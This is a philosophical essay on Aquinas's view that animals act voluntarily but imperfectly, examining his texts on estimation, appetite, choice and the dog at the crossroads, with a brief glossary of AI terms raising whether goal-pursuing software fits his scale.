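# Aquinas on the imperfect voluntariness of animals, and whether AI systems share it

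## What does Aquinas mean by a voluntary act, and where do animals come in?

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), an Italian Dominican friar and influential theologian, held that animals act voluntarily, but imperfectly. On his account, a dog that runs to a bowl of meat has some knowledge of what it is after and moves itself there, whereas a stone falls without any knowledge. But unlike a cook deciding to make dinner, the dog does not know its goal *as* a goal or weigh different ways of reaching it. Aquinas thought praise and blame belong only to acts like the cook's.

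This was a small point in a treatise about human beings. It has a new use now that people build software that pursues goals over many steps, because it is hard to say whether such software is more like the stone, the dog or the cook. To answer that, we need a fairly exact understanding of Aquinas's terms, starting with "voluntary", which for him has little to do with volunteering and does not require a will.

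The main text is two short articles in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas's unfinished textbook of theology. The *Summa* is divided into "questions", and each question into "articles". Every article gives some objections, a quotation from an authority on the other side, Aquinas's own answer, and a reply to each objection. The two articles open question 6 in the First Part of the Second Part (scholars write I-II q.6 aa.1–2). In the 1947 English edition, *The Summa Theologica*, they follow a discussion of happiness. People reach happiness or miss it through what they do, so Aquinas turns next to acts. Some acts belong to human beings alone, while others, the passions, are common to humans and animals. The properly human acts are the voluntary ones, because the will is a rational appetite and only humans have it.

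In article 1, Aquinas therefore asks whether there is anything voluntary in human acts, and in article 2 he asks the same about "irrational animals". Animals are a boundary case because Aquinas has just tied the voluntary to what is distinctively human, while Aristotle, his chief authority in philosophy, had written that animals share in it. Nearly all medieval authors agreed that only humans have reason, but *Animal Rationality* (Oelze, 2018) shows that they debated in detail how much an animal can do without it.

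### From the stone to the human being

Aquinas starts with the source of a movement (*principium*, which older translations render as "principle"). The source is outside a stone when someone throws it upwards, but in the stone itself when it falls. This relies on Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things tend by nature towards a place below. That physics has long been abandoned, but the example only needs the contrast between pushing a thing and letting it do what its nature inclines it to do.

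A thing can have an inner source of movement without being a self-mover. Aquinas holds that everything that acts, acts for an end, so he also asks where its direction towards that end comes from. A falling stone contains the source of its motion, but it can't direct itself to an end, because that requires some knowledge of the end and a stone has none. Something else must have given it the direction. In *De veritate*, an earlier set of disputed questions, Aquinas distinguishes two ways this can happen. An archer drives an arrow at a target without giving the arrow any inclination of its own. Other things receive from whatever directs them a form that makes the inclination theirs, as with the heaviness of a stone.

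Aquinas argues that when a thing does have some knowledge of its end, it contains the source both of its acting and of its acting *for an end*. He says that such things move themselves, and he calls their acts voluntary. He therefore defines a voluntary act as one that comes from a source within the agent, with some knowledge of the end.

A voluntary act can still have an outside cause, because its inner source need not be the first cause in the chain. When a lion sees a stag coming and starts towards it, the stag's movement sets the lion off, but the charge is still the lion's own. Aquinas even says that God moves the human will itself without making its acts any less voluntary.

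So far "some knowledge" has been left loose, and article 2 tightens it by distinguishing perfect from imperfect knowledge of an end. De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, usefully breaks perfect knowledge into three conditions. The agent must

1. apprehend the thing that is the end,
2. understand it as an end, and
3. understand how the act serves that end.

An animal meets only the first. It does so through its senses and its estimative power, the inner sense by which a sheep perceives a wolf as an enemy. This difference in knowledge produces a difference in action. Someone who understands an end as an end can deliberate about it and about the means, and can pursue it or not. An animal apprehends the thing and, in Aquinas's phrase, moves towards it "at once". Aquinas is contrasting this with deliberation. The Latin is *subito*, "suddenly", but he probably doesn't mean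 that the animal acts quickly, since a cat can wait an hour at a mousehole.

Aquinas calls an animal's act imperfectly voluntary because it fits the notion of the voluntary only in part, not because the act is clumsy. A hawk's strike may be flawless as a strike and still be imperfectly voluntary.

Aquinas never draws the results up as a list, but the two articles together yield a scale with four places on it.

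| Case | Source of the movement | Knowledge of the end | What Aquinas calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone thrown upwards | Outside, in the thrower | None | Violent |
| Stone falling | Inside | None | Natural |
| Animal going after food | Inside | Imperfect: it apprehends the thing sought | Imperfectly voluntary |
| Human being who deliberates | Inside | Perfect: the agent knows the end as an end, and how the act serves it | Perfectly voluntary |

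"Violent" here means that the source is outside the thing and that the thing's own inclination contributes nothing. Later in the same question, which New Advent reproduces as *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*, Aquinas says violence is opposed to both the natural and the voluntary, because both come from within. Plants belong with the falling stone, since they grow from an inner source without knowing where their growth is heading.

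The steps of the scale are of different kinds. The falling stone differs from the thrown one because the source of its motion is inside it. The dog differs from the falling stone because it has some knowledge of an end. The human being, like the dog, has both an inner source and knowledge, and differs only in the kind of knowledge. A lot depends on this last difference, because Aquinas bases everything he says about deliberation, mastery and blame on it.

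### No will, no mastery, no praise or blame

Three objections stand at the head of article 2, and they are good ones.

One objection is that "voluntary" (*voluntarium*) comes from *voluntas*, "will", and since will belongs to reason, which animals lack, they cannot do anything voluntary. Aquinas grants that animals have no will, but replies that the word can also be applied to things that have some participation in will, by way of likeness to it. (To "participate" in something, in this technical sense, is to have partially what something else has fully.) The likeness is that animals move towards an end through some kind of knowledge. So "voluntary" does not mean quite the same thing when Aquinas says it of a dog and of a man. The human case sets the standard, and the word applies to the dog because of this likeness.

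Another objection is that human beings are masters of their acts, whereas animals, in a phrase Aquinas takes from the eighth-century theologian John of Damascus, are acted on more than they act. Aquinas largely concedes this. Human mastery comes from deliberation. While people deliberate, their reason is open to opposite conclusions, so their will can go either way. Animals lack this kind of voluntariness, and Aquinas never meant to attribute it to them.

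The remaining objection is that voluntary acts attract praise and blame, again on the authority of John of Damascus, and that animals deserve neither. Aquinas replies that only perfectly voluntary acts attract praise and blame. He could not simply have copied this from Aristotle if Carron (2019) is right, since *Aristotle on Blaming Animals* reads Aristotle as holding animals responsible, at a lower level, for what they do voluntarily.

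Aquinas concedes that animals lack will, mastery over their acts, and liability to praise and blame, so a critic could object that he has kept the word "voluntary" but emptied it of meaning. He would have to answer that animals still move themselves towards something they apprehend, and that this deserves a name. That seems reason enough to keep the word. A falling stone neither moves itself nor apprehends anything, and if the only categories were "natural" and "deliberate", a wolf's hunt would have to be placed in one or the other.

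### The authorities behind the argument

Aquinas counters the three objections with Aristotle's remark, in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that children and irrational animals share in the voluntary. He adds that John of Damascus and Gregory of Nyssa agree. The attribution to Gregory is mistaken. The editor's notes in New Advent identify the book, which Aquinas knew under Gregory's name, as *On Human Nature* by Nemesius, bishop of Emesa in Syria towards the end of the fourth century.

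The three authorities belong to one tradition, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests. John's chapter, *Concerning what is Voluntary and what is Involuntary*, draws on Nemesius almost throughout, as its footnotes show, and Nemesius was reworking Aristotle.

John's chapter shows the problem Aquinas inherited. John writes that voluntariness is "assuredly followed by praise or blame". A page later he writes that "children and irrational creatures perform voluntary actions", though without choice. Together these statements seem to imply that animals can deserve blame, and John does not resolve the conflict. Aquinas uses the first statement as an objection and cites John for the second in support of his own view. The distinction between perfect and imperfect voluntariness lets him accept both.

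Aquinas also changes what the agent has to know. For Aristotle, a voluntary act originates in an agent who knows the particular circumstances: what he is doing, to whom, and with what instrument. The typical failure is a mistake of fact, as when Merope takes her son for an enemy. In the *Summa*, Aquinas instead requires knowledge of the *end*. This has some basis in Aristotle, whose list of circumstances includes the end for which one acts. Aquinas's commentary on Book III, *The Voluntary. Fortitude and Temperance*, explains that this end and the object of the act are the most important items on the list. Still, Aquinas shifts the question from whether the agent has the facts right to what kind of grasp it has of its own goal. A dog can know all the relevant facts about a bowl of meat and still grasp its goal only imperfectly.

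### A Greek word and a Latin one

Nobody could have made the objection from the word "voluntary" in Greek. Aristotle's term for a voluntary act, *hekousion*, shares no root with *boulesis*, his term for rational wish, which the Latin version of the *Ethics* renders as *voluntas*. He could therefore say that an animal acts in a *hekousion* way without seeming to credit it with a will. A Latin author who calls an animal's act *voluntarium* does seem to credit it with one, because the word shares its root with *voluntas*, the word for will.

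The problem is worse in English, where, as Hughes remarks in *Responsibility*, an equivalent is hard to find. Aristotle says that a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm does so *akon*, the opposite of *hekon*, the form of the word used for persons. "Involuntarily" is plainly the wrong translation here, since it suggests something like a sneeze. Hughes mostly uses "willingly" and "unwillingly". These work well for the captain, but applied to animals they again imply a will.

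Aquinas's commentary on the *Ethics*, which dates from about the same years as this part of the *Summa*, suggests that the category is not just an accident of translation. He describes people who deny that acts done from anger or desire are voluntary, because their inner source is a passion and not the will, from which the voluntary takes its name. Aristotle answers that in that case neither animals nor children would act voluntarily. In *The Voluntary. Fortitude and Temperance*, Aquinas explains that people say animals and children act voluntarily because they act *sponte*, of their own accord and by their own movement, and not because they act from will. At the start of the book he had already glossed the voluntary as whatever happens *sponte*, a word he uses roughly as Aristotle used *hekousion*. The English translation has "freely done" for *sponte*, which is unfortunate, because a few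 pages later Aquinas denies that animals have choice.

Aquinas had taken the same position years earlier in *De veritate*, where he writes that Aristotle attributes the voluntary to animals only in the sense of "being opposed to what is violent", and not in the sense of coming from will. The Latin of that article, *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, does not fit easily with the *Summa*. In the article he denies that animals are voluntary by agreeing with will (*convenit*), but in the *Summa* he calls them voluntary because of a certain agreement with will (*convenientia*).

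The two statements are probably compatible, because *De veritate* rules out the use of free choice, and the likeness in the *Summa* falls well short of that. Still, the *Summa* version is better. If "voluntary" meant only "not forced", a falling stone would qualify, since nobody forces it down. Requiring knowledge excludes the stone. Aquinas also requires knowledge in the commentary, where he writes that the voluntary involves a movement of appetite that presupposes cognition. So the middle category does not rest on a Latin etymology, because even without the word for will, the two conditions of an inner source and some knowledge of the end generate the scale in either language.

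### Human acts and acts of a human being

Aquinas distinguishes human acts (*actus humani*), which alone are perfectly voluntary, from mere acts of a human being (*actus hominis*). De Haan's examples of the latter include reflexes, pains, sensations, passions and the surfacing of a memory. These happen in or to a person without any exercise of the mastery that comes with reason and will.

Aquinas thinks a person who acts on impulse still differs from an animal. In his commentary he agrees with Aristotle that what people do on the spur of the moment is voluntary but not chosen, which resembles the dog's case. But he also holds that a man who does something disgraceful in anger deserves blame, because he could have resisted the anger by his will, whereas the dog has no will. The same outward act, such as a sudden lunge, can therefore have a different standing depending on what else the agent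 is able to do.

### Four terms from AI

Placing AI systems on this scale requires a few more terms. A *trained model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted step by step, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. *Reward* is a score that some training procedures give to what a model does; the procedure then changes the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *language model* is a trained model that learns to predict how text continues and can then write text. Developers refine it further in a stage that *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls post-training. Many recent models generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions, often using software tools such as a web browser.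 Engineers ordinarily say that such a system "pursues a goal", but the phrase leaves open whether the system apprehends the goal in any sense Aquinas would recognise.

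## How can an animal know an end without knowing it as an end?

Aquinas still has to explain how a dog can know something about its meat without knowing that the meat is its goal. His explanation uses a theory of the animal mind that he took largely from Aristotle and Avicenna (about 980–1037), a Persian philosopher and physician whose book on the soul had great influence in Latin Europe.

### What the sheep perceives

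In *The Specific Powers of the Soul*, a question in the First Part of the *Summa*, Aquinas uses Avicenna's example of a sheep that sees a wolf and runs. The sheep runs because the wolf is dangerous to it, not because it finds the wolf's colour or shape ugly. Similarly, a bird gathers straw because straw is useful for building a nest, though the straw gives its senses no pleasure. Animals must therefore perceive harmfulness and usefulness, which eyes and ears do not detect. Aquinas calls these features "intentions", a technical term unrelated to intending to do something, and says that animals perceive them through the estimative power.

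Aquinas counts three other inner senses. An animal uses its "common sense" to tell white from sweet, since neither sight nor taste could compare the two. Its imagination keeps what the outer senses have taken in, and its memory keeps what the estimative power has perceived, for example that a certain creature was harmful. Aquinas argues that animals need this storage because without it they would never go looking for things that aren't in front of them. So when he says that an animal moves towards its end "at once", he can't mean that it only reacts to its immediate surroundings.

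Human beings also have an estimative power, but whereas animals perceive harm and usefulness by natural instinct, humans also compare one case with another. Aquinas therefore calls the human version the cogitative power or "particular reason". Perler illustrates the difference in *Why is the Sheep Afraid of the Wolf* with a dog and a person who both meet the dog's owner. The dog perceives the owner as friendly and runs up. The person may notice a friendly face and a slightly frightening gesture, recall a pleasant chat the day before, and conclude that there is nothing to fear. The same person could have reached the opposite conclusion by giving more weight to the gesture.

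Duns Scotus (about 1266–1308), a Franciscan theologian, doubted that animals perceive anything beyond sensible qualities. He imagined a sheep that miraculously looks and sounds exactly like a wolf but keeps its own nature and its affection for its lamb. The lamb would run away, although the sheep has no hostility for it to perceive. Perler suggests Avicenna could reply that the wolfish looks deceive the lamb into perceiving a harmfulness that isn't there. Either view seems compatible with Aquinas's category, because Scotus and Avicenna both have the lamb respond to this animal as one to run from, and neither credits it with a thought about danger in general.

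### Three ways of wanting something

Perceiving the wolf moves the sheep only because the sheep also has an appetite, a power of desire and aversion. In *De veritate*, *Question Twenty-Five* (online at isidore.co), Aquinas distinguishes a desirable thing from the reason it is desirable, such as pleasure or usefulness. He explains how appetites differ by how each relates to that reason.

*Natural appetite*, such as a falling stone's, involves no apprehension of the reason. The stone needs none because its nature gives it a single fixed inclination.

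*Sense appetite* is less narrow. An animal goes after anything that is pleasant or useful to it, so it has to perceive which things are. But it always wants a particular pleasant or useful thing, never pleasure or usefulness as such. Aquinas's example is water, which an animal wants as agreeable to its taste and not as water.

By contrast, *rational appetite*, or will, tends first to goodness itself, and then to particular things because they share in it.

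On this account, an animal can know an end without knowing it as an end, much as it can see a red berry without knowing what colour is. Aquinas himself makes the comparison with colour, saying that we apprehend this coloured thing by sense and the nature of colour by intellect. An animal might sort ripe berries from unripe ones faultlessly and still have no idea of colour. Similarly, a deer goes to water because water is good for it, but it never considers that goodness apart from the water.

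De Haan, in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, uses Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's logic to explain how sheep can run from every wolf, not just one, without being able to think about wolves in general. An animal can recognise a feature that many things share when it encounters the feature in them, but it cannot consider that feature apart from them. So when Aquinas says that the senses attain only particulars, he can still accept that animals sort things into kinds.

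The appetites also differ in what they make necessary. A heavy body has to fall. An animal has to want a particular thing only once it perceives that thing as pleasant or useful, but it is then "unable, while looking at something pleasurable, not to desire it". Human beings cannot help wanting what is good, but no particular thing compels their will, however good it seems.

But an animal doesn't always pursue what it wants. In the next article (isidore.co), Aquinas remarks that an animal will leave a pleasure it is enjoying to enter a fight, and that pain will not make it withdraw. He explains this by dividing sense appetite into two powers, one for what is pleasant and one for overcoming what stands in the way. An animal can therefore give up something it wants because of another passion, which is different from deciding that the thing wasn't worth having.

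### How much of its own movement an animal supplies

Aquinas reaches a similar ranking from a different starting point in New Advent's *Question 18. The life of God*, where he ranks living things by how far they move themselves. A movement involves an end, a form through which the agent acts, and the carrying out of the action. Plants only carry out the action, since their nature has already fixed the form and the end of their growth.

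Animals acquire the form (roughly, the character of a thing as the animal takes it in) for themselves, through their senses. A deer has to see a particular pool to learn what it looks like. Aquinas infers that the better an animal's senses are, the more it moves itself. Shellfish, which he thought had only the sense of touch, merely expand and contract, which he says hardly goes beyond what plants do. Animals that perceive things at a distance can travel to them.

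Aquinas thinks that no animal, however sharp its senses, sets its own end. Nature implants the end, and the animal pursues it by instinct once it perceives a suitable object. To set an end, he thinks, an animal would have to know the proportion between the end and the means to it, and that takes reason.

Aquinas denies that human beings choose all their ends. He says that nature supplies the first principles of human thought, which nobody can doubt, and the last end, happiness, which nobody can help willing. Only God receives nothing of this kind from another. A deer and a human being therefore differ in how much nature settles for them. Nature gives the human being a very general end and leaves open what would serve it, but for the deer it also settles what sort of thing will attract it. So for Aquinas, an agent can have reason and choice even if something else gave it its end.

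### Judging one's own judgment

In the *Summa*'s article on free choice (aquinas.cc's *Whether man has free-will*), Aquinas says that a stone acts without judgment, whereas a sheep judges that it should avoid the wolf. The sheep's judgment is natural and not free, because it comes from instinct and not from *collatio*, "comparison". (The English version has "not from reason", which hides the link with the comparing power described above.) Aquinas likens human comparison to debate and rhetoric, where there are arguments on both sides, and he thinks particular actions can always be argued both ways.

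On Perler's reading, a sheep that makes a "judgment" about a wolf merely associates a set of sensible qualities with harmfulness. He denies that the sheep has a concept of either wolves or danger, or that it thinks a sentence such as "the wolf is dangerous".

In *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, Aquinas argues that a judgment of this kind leaves the sheep without free choice. Unless something prevents it, movement follows appetite, and appetite follows judgment about what to do here and now. An agent therefore controls its movements only if it controls its judgment, and it controls its judgment only if it can judge that judgment. To do this, it must reflect on the judgment and know how it relates to the things it is based on. Aquinas states the same rule in the *Summa contra Gentiles*. In CCEL's translation, he allows animals "a sort of free determination, or action", but not free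 judgment, because only intellect can know its own judgment.

Perler describes a hiker who sees a wolf and becomes frightened, just as the sheep do. The hiker can then ask whether the animal is really an Irish wolfhound, decide that it is, and gradually calm down. According to Aquinas, the sheep cannot ask this, because animals are, in the wording of *De veritate EN 201*, "ignorant of the basis of their judgment".

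Aquinas's own psychology raises a difficulty here. He says in *The Specific Powers of the Soul* that the common sense perceives the acts of the other senses, "as when someone sees that he is seeing". Animals have a common sense, so they should also have some awareness of their own acts. He would presumably reply that noticing that one sees a wolf is different from assessing whether one is right to fear it. That seems correct, but it means that self-awareness alone doesn't confer freedom. The agent must be able to examine the grounds of its judgment.

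Aquinas says that instead of free choice, animals have a likeness of it, which he calls "conditional freedom". They can do a thing if they judge that they should, and refrain if they don't. A dog's limbs are as fit for staying as for running, and in this sense the dog can do either. Its judgment restricts it, because that judgment is "determined to one thing", so an angry dog has to bark and give chase.

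Aquinas allows that experience changes how an animal judges. A beaten dog remembers the beating, perceives as hostile something it did not before, and obeys its trainer out of fear. Avicenna gave a similar example of dogs that run from sticks after people have beaten them with sticks. An animal's judgment can therefore be "natural" without being fixed from birth. Aquinas's point is that the dog, given its memories and what it now perceives, does not choose how it judges the trainer's raised hand.

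### A root, a deer and a traveller

Suppose that a root, a deer and a traveller each reach the same pool.

For Aquinas, to know a thing is to receive its form without becoming like it materially, as the pupil receives a colour without turning that colour. When a root grows into damp soil, the water makes it wet, but on this account that is not even the beginning of knowledge. In *De veritate EN 177* he writes that whatever receives forms only materially cannot know at all, though it can still tend towards something. So the root has a natural appetite for water but no apprehension of it. Its nature fixes both where it tends and how, and the root only does the growing. It cannot hold itself back, though a rock or a dry patch may stop it.

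A thirsty deer sees a pool, or remembers it from yesterday, and perceives it as agreeable. The thirst and the perceived pool together move the deer. It does not think that it needs water and that walking down the slope would be a way to get some. In the article on the voluntary that New Advent reproduces, Aquinas holds that an animal's movement is still its own when a bodily change rouses its appetite, just as it is when the sight of a stag rouses a lion.

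The deer can hold back from drinking in the sense that it is physically able to approach the pool or stay away. A deer that has drunk its fill may ignore the pool. A thirsty one that scents a wolf by the water will probably run, or wait among the trees, because it now perceives something to fear as well as something to drink. But the deer cannot consider its thirst and ask whether this is a good moment to satisfy it. If its fear outweighs its thirst, that happens in the deer without the deer weighing one against the other.

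The traveller feels the same thirst and sees the same pool, but she also knows that the purpose of drinking is to relieve her thirst and keep her fit to reach the next town, and that there may be other ways of achieving both. So she can compare the pool with a well an hour further on, wonder whether the water is clean, or leave it for a companion who is worse off. Her thirst inclines her to drink but doesn't determine whether she will. If she does drink, she could have refrained, and on Aquinas's view this is because she could have reasoned to a different conclusion.

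She could lose this ability. Perler quotes Aquinas as saying that people driven out of their minds by violent anger or desire follow their passion by necessity, as animals do. A traveller driven mad by thirst would be in the same position as the deer.

### From the senses to the lack of mastery

Put together, these texts yield an argument that starts from how animals know and ends with their lack of mastery over their acts.

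1. An animal knows only through its outer and inner senses, and through these it perceives only particular things, such as this pool or that wolf.
2. To know something as an end, and an act as a means to it, an agent must understand what makes the thing worth seeking and how the act serves it. This requires considering goodness or usefulness apart from particular good or useful things. An animal therefore has no grasp of the relation of means to end.
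3. To deliberate is to compare possible means in the light of an end. An animal therefore does not deliberate.
4. An agent that cannot deliberate cannot examine its judgment and replace it with another. What it judges in a given situation therefore depends on its nature and its memories, and they fix a single outcome.
5. Appetite follows judgment, and movement follows appetite unless something prevents it. The animal therefore moves towards the thing at once, and is not master of its act.

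The argument depends most on the inference that animals, because they perceive only particulars, have no grasp of means and ends. If an animal could relate means to ends while perceiving only particulars, it might deliberate in a modest way, and the rest of the argument would fail.

Aquinas's own examples raise a difficulty for this move. The straw is a means and the nest is an end, and he says that the bird perceives the straw as useful. But how can it do so without perceiving any relation between the two? He has to answer that the bird perceives this straw as something to gather, and that the connection with the nest lies in the bird's natural instinct and not in anything it understands.

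A harder problem is that the relation between *this* straw and *this* nest is itself particular, so a restriction to particulars doesn't obviously rule out perceiving it. Aquinas also holds that the human cogitative power has a bodily organ and deals only with particulars, yet compares them. Dealing only with particulars therefore cannot prevent comparison. He says in *The Specific Powers of the Soul* that the human power owes its superiority to its nearness to reason, by "a sort of overflow". This preserves his conclusion but changes the argument. On this account, animals fail to compare because they lack reason, which would assist their senses, and we can establish that they lack reason only by looking at what they do.

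The most doubtful step is the inference that because animals don't deliberate, only one outcome is possible. Gregory of Rimini, a fourteenth-century philosopher whom Perler sets against Aquinas, observed that an animal sometimes goes to a piece of bread it sees and sometimes doesn't. He concluded that the animal must judge the bread's usefulness as well as perceive it, and that this judgment can vary. One could object that the animal was hungry the first time and full the second. Perler answers for Gregory that even a well-fed animal may judge bread useful, for instance because it has young to feed, so hunger alone doesn't determine its judgment.

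Gregory's other example is better. An animal that wants something sweet goes to a thing because of its colour, tastes it, finds it isn't sweet, and leaves it. The animal seems to separate two features it had taken to go together, and so to correct a mistake.

Perler thinks Aquinas, by contrast, treats an animal as "some kind of cognitive automaton" that always apprehends a given object in the same way. This is a little unfair, since the beaten dog comes to apprehend things differently. But Perler is right that Aquinas attributes such changes to what happens to the animal, whereas Gregory thinks the animal rearranges its perceptions itself.

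De Haan, who is much more sympathetic to Aquinas, also finds it "misleading" to say that nature determines an animal's appetite to one thing. He would rather say that nature confines the animal to a limited variety of goods within its environment. He adds that the sheep is a poor model for animal behaviour in general, because most people would also run from a wolf. The wolf is a better model, since it tells prey from other animals, tries to take it by surprise, and hunts in a coordinated pack.

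Aquinas can give up the claim of a single fixed outcome without losing much, because he needs only the weaker premise that an animal cannot ask whether it has judged well. Suppose a wolf has several courses open to it, and which one it takes depends on its hunger, its memories and the rest of the pack. That wouldn't make the wolf master of its acts, because mastery requires the ability to examine one's own judgment, which an animal can lack even if its behavior varies. De Haan insists that animals are flexible but accepts that they lack this mastery.

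Gregory's disappointed animal tests this weaker premise, since it does seem to revise a judgment. Aquinas could reply that a new perception, the unpleasant taste, replaced the old one, and that the animal never examined either. This reply is plausible for a single mouthful but would be less plausible for an animal that worked out a new solution to a problem before trying it, so the argument depends on what animals can do.

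## How close do animals come to intention, choice and deliberation?

Shortly after the articles on the voluntary, Aquinas divides human action into components and asks whether animals share six of them. Suppose a woman goes to visit her sister. She *intends* the visit. She deliberates about how to get there, *consents* to the train and the bus as acceptable ways to travel, and *chooses* the train. She *commands* the journey, which for Aquinas means that her reason directs her to carry it out, and she *uses* her legs to walk to the station. Once she arrives, she *enjoys* the visit. Aquinas devotes no article to whether animals deliberate, because he takes it as settled that they don't.

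| Component | What Aquinas denies to animals | What he leaves them |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (q.11 a.2) | Enjoyment based on knowing what makes a thing an end and a good | Imperfect enjoyment of a particular good, such as food |
| Intention (q.12 a.5) | Directing a movement, their own or another's, to an end | Tending to an end because natural instinct moves them towards it |
| Choice (q.13 a.2) | Picking one of several things to which their appetite is open | Taking one thing rather than another because their appetite naturally inclines to it |
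| Consent (q.15 a.2) | Applying their appetite to something to be done, or holding it back | The movement of appetite, and an impulse that produces the act |
| Use (q.16 a.2) | Applying their limbs to a task, knowing how the limb serves it | Doing things with their limbs by natural instinct |
| Command (q.17 a.2) | Directing themselves to act | An impulse to act, which arises once they perceive something as suitable or harmful |

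Aquinas treats only enjoyment the way he treats the voluntary. In *Whether to enjoy belongs to the rational creature alone*, he again distinguishes perfect from imperfect knowledge of an end, and concludes that rational beings enjoy things perfectly, animals imperfectly, and everything else not at all. A dog enjoys its meat, for example, but a stone takes no pleasure in reaching the ground, even though it tends toward it.

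The article on intention in Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* explains why enjoyment is the exception. Enjoying something means coming to rest in it, which does not require ordering one thing to another, as intending does. Aquinas applies the same test to use. An animal can perceive a thing in isolation, but referring that thing to something else takes reason, so a bull that strikes with its horns does not, in this technical sense, use them. Several of the denials in the table therefore depend on the claim that animals cannot relate a means to an end, a claim Aquinas had trouble deriving from the fact that they perceive only particulars.

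### Is anything left of the middle category?

In the articles on intention and choice, Aquinas seems to move animals back towards the level of stones. He says that animals intend an end only in the sense in which nature does, and again uses the archer's arrow as his comparison. But nature also intends ends in stones and plants, so this sense of intention doesn't distinguish a dog from a stone. On choice, he considers a sheep that eats one grass and refuses another. In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*, he replies that the sheep chooses no more than fire does when it rises instead of falling.

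Imperfect voluntariness still differs from natural tendency. In the same reply, Aquinas says that the sheep's appetite moves once its senses or imagination present the grass, and fire needs no such presentation. In the article on intention, he likewise says that animals move to an end through *desiring* it. On the strictest reading of these articles, however, imperfect voluntariness involves little beyond apprehension and desire.

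He is also not quite consistent about how much control this involves. *Whether command belongs to irrational animals?* gives Avicenna's view as an objection: appetite commands movement, muscles and nerves carry it out, and animals have all of these. Aquinas answers that only reason can direct, so an animal's soul moves its body without commanding it. Yet in the earlier article on enjoyment he wrote that animals' appetites "do not command with freedom", which suggests that they command in some other way.

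His article on consent contains the most useful argument of the six. A stick can touch a stone, but only someone with the power to move the stick can *apply* it to the stone. Similarly, an animal's appetite moves towards something, but the animal doesn't apply its appetite to that thing. An objector argues that in humans consent comes before the finished act, so if animals never consented they would never finish anything. Aquinas replies that one effect can have different causes. Fire hardens bricks and cold hardens water, so a thing can become hard without fire. Likewise, an act that follows from consent in a human can follow from the impulse of appetite in an animal.

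This reply is fair, and it applies to much more than consent. It means that no one can infer that an animal deliberated just because it did what a deliberating person would do. It also makes Aquinas's position hard to test, because he can give the same answer to any clever behaviour.

### One instinct, or several kinds of animal act?

According to what De Haan calls the standard reading, human action needs many distinct operations of reason and will, but a single undivided instinct explains everything that animals do. On this reading, all six entries in the right-hand column of the table describe that one instinct. De Haan rejects this view in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*. He reads each article as introducing a distinct, nonrational version of enjoyment, intention, choice, consent, use or command, and he thinks the standard reading impoverishes both Aquinas and the study of animals.

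As a reading of the text, De Haan's proposal fits some articles better than others. It fits enjoyment exactly. It fits consent fairly well, since there Aquinas distinguishes the movement of appetite from the active applying of it. It fits use badly, because Aquinas says that only a rational animal consents or uses, and it fits command worst of all. Defenders of the standard reading can also point out that Aquinas mentions "natural instinct", or something close to it, every time. De Haan describes Aquinas's qualifying words as "mere placeholders and promissory notes", so he is partly proposing what a Thomist ought to say next.

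The proposal is, however, a much better account of animals than the alternative. De Haan separates the mere *acts* of an animal, such as its reflexes and reactions, from *animal actions*, a distinction modeled on Aquinas's between acts of a human being and human acts. On this division, a sheep's flight is a reaction and a wolf's hunt is an action, a difference that using one word for both would hide.

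De Haan holds that animals can have actions, although a Thomist might object that Aquinas calls the operations of sense appetite "passions", things an animal undergoes. De Haan replies that this description fits the appetite considered in isolation, but that an animal action arises when the animal both perceives something as worth seeking by some course of behaviour and desires it. Neither the perception nor the desire is an action on its own, and the same is true of reasoning and willing in human beings.

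De Haan argues that animals don't grasp why their behaviour makes sense. They can learn that an activity regularly brings a result, and rats will even stop working for a food that has lost its appeal. But he thinks animals follow rules without formulating them, and he denies that they thereby understand the result *as* a reason for the activity.

His correction about the finite variety of goods weakens Aquinas's article on choice more than he acknowledges. Aquinas argues there that choice requires several things to choose from, that sense appetite is fixed on one particular thing, and that animals therefore cannot choose. If nature instead fixes an animal on a limited range of goods, the argument loses its main premise. A deer that is both hungry and thirsty has at least two things it could go for.

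Aquinas can replace the premise with one drawn from a later article of the same question. He considers a hungry man between two equally appetising portions of food at the same distance. An objector says that the man could not move towards either one. Aquinas answers that nothing stops the man from looking for some respect in which one portion is better (New Advent). The deer can't look for a further consideration. It goes to the grass or the water according to which attracts it more, so one could say that it selects without choosing. This version of the argument doesn't need the comparison with fire, and it allows an animal's behaviour to vary a great deal.

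### The dog at the crossroads

Aquinas knew of a case that looks like more than selection. A hound following a stag comes to a place where the stag could have taken any of three roads. The hound sniffs at one road and then another, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads, did not take the first or second, and therefore took the third.

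The story was already about fifteen hundred years old. Oelze traces it to Chrysippus, a Stoic logician who used it to illustrate this form of argument and did not mean to credit dogs with reason. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus later used it against the Stoics as evidence that dogs do reason, and Christian writers such as Basil of Caesarea and Ambrose of Milan passed it on to the Middle Ages. Most medieval authors accepted it as a fair description of how dogs behave, although a real dog might well sniff the last road too.

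Aquinas uses the example of the dog as an objection to his own view, and he doesn't dispute the facts. He replies that the dog has a natural inclination to highly ordered behaviour, and that this order comes from God, who made its nature, as the order in a clock comes from the clockmaker. His evidence is that all members of a species act alike. Oelze notes that Aquinas elsewhere gives the examples of swallows, which all build the same kind of nest, and spiders, which all spin the same kind of web.

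Uniform behaviour is decent evidence that spiders do not reason, but poor evidence that the dog does not, because reasoners in the dog's position would also behave uniformly. Ten logicians who reached the same crossroads and ruled out the same two roads would all take the third. Aquinas needs behaviour that is uniform where reasoning would make it vary, such as swallows all building their nests one way when several would work.

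De Haan calls Aquinas's response "far too indeterminate to be adequate", which seems right. Saying that the dog is naturally inclined to do such things doesn't explain what happens in the dog. A better reply would describe how a process simpler than reasoning could lead the dog to the same road. For example, a hound in full chase that has lost the scent on two roads might just run down the only opening it has not tried, without thinking that the stag must have gone *somewhere*.

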